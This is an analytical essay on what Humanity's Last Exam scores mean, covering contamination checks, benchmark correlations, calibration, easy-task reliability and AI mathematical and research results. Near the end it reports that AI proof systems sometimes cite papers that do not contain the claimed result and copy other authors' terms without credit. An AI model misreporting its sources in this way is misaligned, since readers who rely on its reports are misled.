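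Wang and colleagues report that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%. For HLE, this figure seems to come from comparing the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions with its 20.8% on those where no search result pointed to a dataset or exam site. The comparison assumes that both groups of questions were equally hard. In most of the suspicious cases, the agent received only a link and did not read the question or answer on the page, so four points is probably an overestimate.

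Developers can reduce these leaks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model appeared to have taken it from an HLE source. Other developers may do less. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that scores may be inflated without filtering, and gives a badge to agents whose developers mention some form of filtering, even if they haven't shown that it works.

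### Questions in the training data

Exposure during training is harder to detect, because it leaves no list of retrieved pages to inspect. As a precaution, the *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately, since their developers could see the public questions. Access did not guarantee a high score, as Claude 4 Sonnet, one of these later models, did no better than o1.

HLE contains a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find copies of the exam and remove them from training data. This works only if everyone who reposts the questions keeps the string, but Han and colleagues found copies where people had deleted it.

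Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, 17 months after the exam's release, so its training data could easily include HLE questions or discussions of them. In the system card, Anthropic mentions filtering its training data and removing duplicates in general, but its description of the HLE test covers leaks through search and not whether it kept the questions out of training. The company acknowledges that it cannot rule out some contamination on another test, which uses mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, and the same caution is sensible for HLE.

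Outsiders can look for signs of exposure in other ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, by searching the web for its questions, rewording them to see whether accuracy fell, and testing whether models could reconstruct them from memory. The web search identified 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, while 72.5% produced signs of memorisation in the reconstruction test. The results differ so much partly because models don't necessarily learn every question that is online, and they can recognise a question without remembering the answer. Neither figure can be applied to HLE, because MMLU has been public for about four years longer.

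Developers can prepare a model for HLE without using any of its questions. A company could pay specialists to write thousands of similar problems and train the model on them, much as students cram from practice papers. This would make the model better at short-answer academic questions in general, though perhaps at little else.

A published score can also rise without any change to the model if the developer uses the highest effort setting or leaves out the questions with images, as xAI did for Grok 4 Heavy. Zoom AI notes that scores on the text-only part are generally higher than scores on the full exam.

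### The held-out sets

The organisers could use their two private sets to test whether a model had been exposed to the public questions. If it scored 70% on the public exam and 55% on equally difficult private questions, exposure would be the most likely explanation for the gap. With 500 private questions, the margin of error on the private score would be about plus or minus four points, so the test could detect a 15-point gap but not a two-point one.

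No results from the private sets are public, and Scale Labs states on its leaderboard page that it does not currently report any. The organisers have also moved some of the private questions into HLE-Rolling. HLE-Diamond cannot replace the private sets, because Artificial Analysis lists its questions as not private.

Using a private set also risks exposing it. To test a model that runs only on a company's computers, the organisers have to send the company their questions. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required that it be able to keep the data, and the foundation did not want to expose its private puzzles.

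BrowseComp, another benchmark, tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), Fan and colleagues wrote similar questions about facts from the previous 90 days. People solved about as many of the new questions as of the old ones, but models with tools scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower on the new ones, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

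A model can have learned an older fact from an ordinary web page, so that gap does not measure leaked answers. The same comparison on HLE would be easier to interpret. The organisers collected the first private set together with the public questions, so a model has had the same chance to learn the subject matter of both.

### Using the exam's own mistakes

Errors in HLE's answer key provide another way to check whether models have memorized answers. A correct answer could come from reasoning or memory, but a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key is much less likely to have reasoned its way there. On the mathematics question with the wrong formula in the key, a model working alone could make a mistake, but it would be unlikely to arrive at that particular formula.

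Suppose testers collect questions with wrong official answers. Let $r$ be the share on which a model gives the official answer, and $c$ the share on which it would do so anyway, by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's author. If the model repeats every answer it has memorised, the share it has memorised is

$$m = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}.$$

If $r$ is 24% and $c$ is 5%, then $m$ is 20%. A model with these values that scored 80% on the sound questions would have scored about 75% without the memorised answers. It would lose only five points because it could have solved most of the questions it had memorised anyway.

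Estimating $c$ is the difficult part. Models trained before January 2025 cannot have seen the published exam, but those used in the difficulty filter can't be used for the estimate, because the filter removed every exact-match question to which one of them gave the official answer. The check works best on questions with an arbitrary error, such as a misprint. Multiple-choice questions are less suitable because a model can easily pick the same wrong option by chance.

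Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty questions for *HLE-Verified*, and their results give some evidence against memorisation by models from late 2025. Before the repairs, the models gave the official answer to at most about 20% of these questions, and they did better afterwards. A model that had memorised most of the answer key would have done well before the repairs and worse afterwards.

This is good evidence that those models had not memorised most of the exam, but it does not rule out some memorisation. Some repairs changed a question's wording but not its answer. The team also used models to find faults, which made memorised errors easier to miss. The models were also about a year older than Fable 5.2.

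Outsiders could repeat the check with public data. Stanford's AIMS Lab has posted question-by-question results for 19 models on 1,792 HLE questions, although only 39% of the possible model-question pairs have results. On a question with a wrong official answer, a mark of "correct" means the model matched the error. The check can miss a model that learned from a corrected version of the exam, because that model would have memorised the right answers.

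### How much each cause could explain

The best score has risen by 66 points since o1's 8.0%. Without tools, Fable 5.1 scored about 53 points higher than o1, so neither tools nor answers found by searching can explain that part of the rise. Fable 5.2 with tools scored another 13 points higher. If it benefits from tools about as much as earlier Claude models did, tools account for four to eight of those 13 points. Leaked answers probably contributed less than a point, given Han and colleagues' results and Anthropic's precautions.

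Longer working time could explain a substantial part of the 53 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but most of the index's tests are very different from HLE, so the gain on HLE could be much larger or smaller.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the 53-point rise. To get from 8% to 60.9% by memory alone, a model would have to memorise about 57% of the answer key, and it would repeat the key's mistakes at about that rate. The models from late 2025 repeated them far less often. Memorised answers should also help equally with every type of question, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did much better on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions than on its knowledge questions. All of this evidence is compatible with a smaller effect of perhaps five or ten points.

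The largest cause of the rise is therefore probably better knowledge and reasoning, together with the ability to use more working time. Riemer and Peter could still be right that developers trained their models hard for questions of this kind. None of the checks for leaked questions would detect such training, and it would raise scores on the private sets too.

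## Whether a high exam score predicts other abilities

If training for questions like HLE's has also built wider abilities, the models with the highest scores should do well at other tasks too. Riemer and Peter think we can't assume this, because an exam that predicts competence in people may not predict it in machines. Researchers can check by giving the same models many different tests.

### How scores on different benchmarks go together

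One simple check is to rank models by their scores on two benchmarks and compare the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Epoch AI calculated the correlation for every pair in a group of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two of different kinds, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. A model's rank in one field is therefore quite a good guide to its rank in another.

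Because the rankings agree so well, Epoch AI also combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models rate higher if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks rate as harder if capable models do badly on them. Few models have taken all the benchmarks, so a plain average would favour models that took the easy ones.

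The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the capability of the model and $D$ is the difficulty of the test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If one model has taken both an old test and a new one, its two scores help to show how much harder the new test is. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the old test with a model that took only the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adds that the method makes no assumption about how fast capabilities grow.

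A model can have one index value but very different scores on individual tests. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium effort setting, an index of about 142. The model scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how well a single number can summarize a model's benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, so a model that was above average on one benchmark tended to be above average on the others.

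HLE is not among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights, which make up 80% of the total. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the largest weight and is the most similar of the 12 to HLE. HLE scores very likely follow the same pattern. But most models scored below 10% on HLE until well into 2025, and an exam that nearly every model fails is poor at ranking them. HLE's correlations with other benchmarks in that period would probably understate the true relationship.

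Researchers also disagree about how many common factors there are. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found that a few underlying skills explained most of the results. The *ADELE technical blog* lists earlier studies that found one, two or three factors, and attributes the disagreement mainly to the studies' different choices of models and benchmarks.

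### Why newer models rank higher on almost everything

A high correlation between two benchmarks does not show that they measure the same ability. For example, researchers might test ten models from 2023 and ten from 2026 on chemistry and drawing. They might find that the older models average 20% on both tests and the newer ones 80%, with individual scores typically about 10 points from their group's average. Even if chemistry and drawing scores were uncorrelated among models from the same year, the correlation across all 20 models would be about 0.9, because developers improved both abilities between 2023 and 2026.

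Epoch AI warns that its correlations between benchmarks can depend on which models each benchmark covers. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings may well differ from one benchmark to another.

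The same problem affects attempts to find general intelligence in correlations between benchmark scores. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. On that definition, a model could answer questions in a hundred subjects without being generally intelligent. In Krakauer's preliminary results for models released between 2019 and 2025, all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks are positive. But six years of progress could make them positive even if the abilities had little to do with each other. Human intelligence tests largely avoid this problem because they compare people with others of the same age.

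Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for why models improve at so many things at once, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep explanation, a single ability lies behind success on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. On the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But if the deep explanation is right, a model that has got better at HLE has probably got better at running a café too, whereas if the contingent one is right, someone has to train it to run a café.

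The analysis contains a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Epoch AI found a second component, smaller than the general one and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the bottom five. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, and suggests checking whether results on an unusual test that developers have not trained for correlate with results on the other tests.

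### The ten areas in *A Definition of AGI*

Correlations can only cover abilities that have a benchmark. *A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, is also HLE's senior author, starts from a list of human abilities instead. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of cognitive abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results correlate in people. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests in each of ten areas and scored two models on them. In the table, each area is worth 10 points, and the last column roughly compares the area with the questions on HLE.

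| Area | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Does HLE test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | Yes, but mostly specialist knowledge |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typos | 6 | 10 | Mainly reading the question |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | Yes, at a higher level |
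| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 | Mainly deduction |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 | Indirectly |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new people, stories and instructions | 0 | 0 | No |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 | Partly |
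| Visual processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 | A little |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 | No |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 | No |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | |

HLE mainly tests knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 earned 26 of the 30 points in those areas, but only 31 of the 70 points in the other seven areas. Someone who judged it by academic questions would have greatly overestimated its other abilities.

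Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 14 came from those academic areas. Another six came from hearing, because GPT-4 could not process sound. The hearing gain seems to fit the contingent explanation better, since improving at algebra does not teach a model to recognise speech. Reasoning and mathematics improved together, as the deep explanation would predict, but two models are far too few to decide between the explanations.

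Long-term memory, which models lack, is the clearest example of an ability that an HLE score does not measure. Tests for it include asking a model for the name of someone it met yesterday, or how the draft of the user's novel ended. A person without this kind of memory could not hold down most jobs, however well they did in exams. Developers can partly make up for the lack by putting a long record of earlier work into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strength to hide a weakness, and they think it will fail for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

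They say the same about searching the web to make up for unreliable recall, which a model can do when it takes HLE with tools.

As of August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It had no results for any model that scored above 50% on HLE, so we can't tell from it whether the later gains on the exam came with better memory.

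One objection to the definition is that the total depends on arbitrary weights. If the three academic areas made up 60% of the total instead of 30%, GPT-5 would score about 70. Adding up the scores also fits badly with the paper's comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. On that view, the lowest score should matter most, and GPT-5 would be no closer to AGI than GPT-4, since both scored zero for storing memories.

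Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and that a model could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, partly defends the approach. It credits the definition with setting a clear standard of comparison, the well-educated adult, and building on a long history of human testing. But it points out that the tests and weights for AI were chosen later, and that the age of the theory doesn't justify them.

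The reply holds for the list of scores but not for the total. A zero for memory storage is informative under any weighting, but nobody has measured the distance implied by "57% of the way to AGI". A more serious problem is that the ten areas reflect how abilities go together in people, and researchers have not found the same ten in models. This matters less if the areas are used only to check whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, as they are in the paper.

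### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

A team at Google built an exam that is close to the opposite of HLE. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 short tasks that most people can do without special knowledge, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half of the tasks include an image. All 18 models came out on or after 21 July 2026, so differences in age should affect the comparison much less than they affect correlations over several years.

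The tasks come in families of four, and those in each family need the same skill. In one family, each picture shows words with letters in different colours. The first task is to name the colour of the second letter in every word, and all four people who tried it got it right. The second is to name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign, and the right answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. The third is to name the colour of every vowel in a phrase, and the fourth is to name the colour of the second consonant in every word on a whiteboard.

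Each model attempts every task six times. The usual measure, accuracy on a single try, is the share of all these attempts that are correct. The stricter measure is the chance that a model would get all four tasks right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For a task with $c$ correct attempts out of six, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct:

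$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

They then multiply the results for the four tasks. Suppose a model makes one mistake on the neon sign and none on the other three tasks. It gets 23 of 24 attempts right, so its single-try accuracy is 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six neon sign attempts avoid the mistake, so its score for the whole family is 33%. The measure is harsh, but an office that uses a model to read thousands of forms would also care about occasional mistakes.

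The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, although each got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest reported score on HLE, came ninth with 73.7%. Nearly every model solved at least one task in nearly every family on at least one try, so the models rarely lacked the skill altogether.

They also failed some tasks consistently rather than at random. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better than that because it repeatedly failed the same few tasks. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from tasks that it sometimes got right.

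Artificial Analysis has also tested five of the models on HLE-Diamond. The table lists them in order of those results. The other columns are from *Humanity's First Exam*, and the last one counts only families that test vision.

| Model, in order of HLE-Diamond score | Single tries | All 16 tries in a family | All 16 tries, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
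| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

Within each company, the models that did better on the hard exam, HLE-Diamond, also did better on the easy one. This doesn't hold across companies, since both OpenAI models beat all three Claude models on the easy tasks, although Claude models came first and third of the five on HLE-Diamond. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, and the pattern within companies may be partly because newer models are better at both. But the table does show that a model can lead on expert questions and be well behind on simple ones.

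Vision accounts for much of the difference. HLE contains few images, so a model can lose most of the marks on image questions and still get a high total. The older Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis had a similar weakness. Fable 5.2 also lost some marks to safety refusals, but its score would rise only to 76.9% if Kelly and colleagues counted every refusal and technical failure as correct.

The tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. In the trials for the new exam, people were most accurate on vision tasks and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, while models showed the reverse pattern. Models nearly always solved logical deductions, which people often got wrong, but did badly at counting objects. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This is a good reason not to infer what a model can do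 from what a person with the same skill could do. A person who can work out a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene can certainly count mugs, but counting mugs may be harder for a model than working out the inscription.

More working time does not solve the problem for visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. Some mistakes are consistent with models retrieving familiar answers. In about 8% of wrong attempts, the model either answered the well-known version of a puzzle, missing a detail the testers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Visual errors occurred in 73% of wrong attempts.

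The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of their trial models had failed, so they are not typical of everyday requests. People got 90.8% of the original tasks right on a single try, which is lower than Fable 5.2's average over all the tasks. Nobody asked them to do whole families four times. If their mistakes were random, they would get all 16 attempts right only about 21% of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster too, so the real figure could be much higher, but the comparison is incomplete without it.

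### Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

An unreliable model is less of a problem if it can tell its users which answers to check. HLE's calibration error is meant to capture this. The calculation groups answers by how confident the model said it was, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and takes a kind of average in which large gaps count for more:

$$\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,(\text{confidence}_g-\text{accuracy}_g)^2}$$

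Here $n_g$ is the number of answers in a group and $N$ is the total. For example, a model might give 60 answers with 90% confidence and get 30 of them right, and give another 40 with 50% confidence and get 20 right. The gap is 40 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is about 31%.

Calibration errors on HLE have fallen far below GPT-4o's 89%. But calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if a model's stated confidence stays the same. GPT-4o's results are roughly what one would expect from a model that gave 92% confidence for every answer. If such a model got 55% of its answers right, its calibration error would be only 37%.

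The last column of the table gives the error each model would have had if it had always stated 92% confidence. The first four results come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The 2026 results come from Scale AI's leaderboard as of February and the Scale Labs page after its September update.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 92% confident |
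|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 34.4% | 46% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 45.9% | 50% | 46% |
| Top score (September 2026) | 54.8% | 39% | 37% |
| Second-highest score (September 2026) | 46.5% | 20% | 46% |

GPT-5 expressed less confidence in its answers than GPT-4o did, since its calibration error was 17 points lower than it would have been at GPT-4o's level of confidence. Opus 4.6 also expressed less confidence than GPT-4o, though the difference was smaller. The model with the top score in September did not. Its error of 39% is less than half of GPT-4o's, but getting more questions right could account for the whole improvement.

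Accuracy on the exam also predicts calibration poorly among strong models. Two models on the September leaderboard got 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions right, but one had a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%. The model with the lower error is much more useful to someone who has to decide which answers to check.

Outside HLE, users seldom ask a model for a confidence percentage, so it also matters whether the model expresses doubt unprompted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues examined cases where models had gone wrong. Claude models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of theirs, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged on correct answers, so a model that hedged on everything would score well without helping users tell which answers to doubt.

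## Whether exam ability extends to open-ended research

Every HLE question had a known answer before a model saw it. Researchers work on questions that nobody has answered, and they often have to find those questions themselves. In 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In the same year AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks on their own, wrote research papers that experts firmly rejected. These results are easier to reconcile if we separate solving a stated problem from choosing what to study.

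### One topic, three kinds of work

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a puzzle about placing nine dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. A straight row gives eight pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. The maximum is 18, achieved by arranging the dots as three triangles with one-inch sides, with each corner also an inch from the matching corners of the other two. "What is the largest number of pairs for nine dots?" is a closed-ended question, though probably too easy for HLE.

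Nobody has a formula that gives the maximum for any number of dots. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured how fast the maximum grows as the number of dots increases, and for 80 years nobody could prove or refute it. Anyone working on the conjecture could not look up the answer, but the question was fixed, and specialists could check a proposed proof line by line.

Erdős also had to think of the problem and decide that it was worth working on. That was open-ended work, and so is deciding what geometers should study next. Two mathematicians could choose different questions and both do valuable work, or either could spend years on correct results that interest nobody. They can't use a proof checker to predict which will happen.

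HLE tests only closed-ended questions. To find out how models do at the other kinds of work, researchers have to give them that work.

### How a model disproved Erdős's conjecture

Let $n$ be the number of dots. A large square grid with one-inch spacing has about $2n$ pairs of dots an inch apart, because each dot away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and each pair uses two dots. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the spacing. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, a dot five steps along is an inch away, and so is a dot three steps across and four up, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Most dots then have 12 others exactly an inch away, which makes about $6n$ pairs. With a spacing of 1/65 of an inch, most dots have 36, which makes about $18n$ pairs if the grid is big enough.

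By choosing the spacing to suit $n$, Erdős could get

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of the best possible arrangement. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs can grow no faster than $n^{4/3}$, which left a wide gap between what people could build and what they could rule out.

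On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The original proof did not give a value for $\delta$, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that 0.014 works. A far smaller value would also refute the conjecture, and nine mathematicians include a simplified argument where $\delta$ is about $6\times10^{-38}$ in their discussion of the result, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

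Mathematicians can describe Erdős's grid with Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The number of dots at a given distance then depends on how a number splits into prime factors. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries. These produce a lattice of points in many dimensions, which the proof projects onto the plane. To show that suitable number systems exist, the model used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but were surprised that the tools could settle a question about dots.

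OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and had not trained it specially for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, and the paper has no human co-authors. Outside mathematicians then verified the proof, although Scientific American reports that they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

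### Patience or new ideas

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains in the *Remarks* why people had missed the construction. A mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to complete the construction. HLE covers specialist knowledge, so it tests something like the last of these, but it hardly tests the others. An exam question comes with an assurance that somebody has found the answer, so a model never has to decide whether an unpromising approach is worth months of work.

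Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős right. Gowers spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to need a major new idea, whereas a computer could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though Gowers does not claim that this happened.

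Gowers also describes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert a series of yes-or-no hints, such as whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. If the expert needs $k$ hints and then takes time $t$ to work out the proof, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t.$$

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try every possible series of them. Ten hints make 1,024 possibilities, and 30 make more than a billion. By this measure, a solver who can explore a thousand approaches without tiring needs about ten fewer hints, so patience can replace some insight. The *Remarks* do not give a score for the unit distance proof, and Gowers admits that the measure needs refining. For example, the hint to look for a counterexample should count for more than one yes-or-no answer, because most experts were convinced that no counterexample existed.

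Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Wood also complained that the model had not credited similar ideas in the literature. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the model was lucky to hit on a case where experts had missed something, but guessed that such cases were not rare.

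Even with these reservations, the model did answer a question nobody had been able to answer. The answer also seems to have interested other researchers quickly. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), a paper from the same month about how many different sums and products a set of numbers must have, cites the *Remarks*.

### The results that followed

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a certain determinant of a map built from polynomials is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

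In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the proof came with a computer-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, for which an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

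The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is very hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. *The Mathocalypse* by Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgement is good evidence that by October models could do more than recombine known tools, though in May it was reasonable to think they could not.

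In November, AI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. P versus NP remains open.

### A test that counts failures

These successes do not show how often models fail, because companies seldom announce the problems their models could not solve. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this by fixing a set of problems in advance and publishing the results for all of them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' research. The contributors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages.

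OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the systems. Academic teams built the others, which call public models repeatedly and check or combine their work. The organisers ran every system themselves, allowed no human help and set a 24-hour limit. Expert referees then reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

The best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. For seven problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that referees considered flawless or in need of only minor corrections. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

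The referees often found that a solution covered routine steps in great detail but dealt only briefly with the hardest one, sometimes calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. An exam that marks only final answers would miss this fault. Systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the contributor's proof of a similar result. Several of these solutions copied the contributor's terms and labels without citing the earlier paper.

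As with HLE, the selection process affects what the score means. Before choosing the problems, the contributors tried them on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the final ten. A model that solved seven therefore did well on problems that similar models had failed. But the problems were easier than open ones in an important respect, because the organisers knew that each had a fairly short proof.

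In June, Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians' problem-solving skills. That report came before the Jacobian counterexample and the autumn proofs, and it is a poor guide to December's models. On its launch page for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

Abouzaid and colleagues did not test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. They thought this was at least as important as proving things, but had no concrete proposal for measuring it.

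### Six days to write a paper

One way to test whether a model can do open-ended research is to give it a project that people have just finished but not yet published. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data has drifted away from the kind of data a model can handle.

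The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each received the main research question, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents were good at the technical work. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the many technical problems they met. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would run into errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

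The agents went wrong when they had to judge what the evidence meant and what to do next. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when these failed, concluded that no signal of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

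The agents could also ask an AI reviewer for criticism. Across 15 rounds, the reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a different approach. Both agents had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end. But they abandoned their ambitious initial claims when the experiments failed, rather than faking success.

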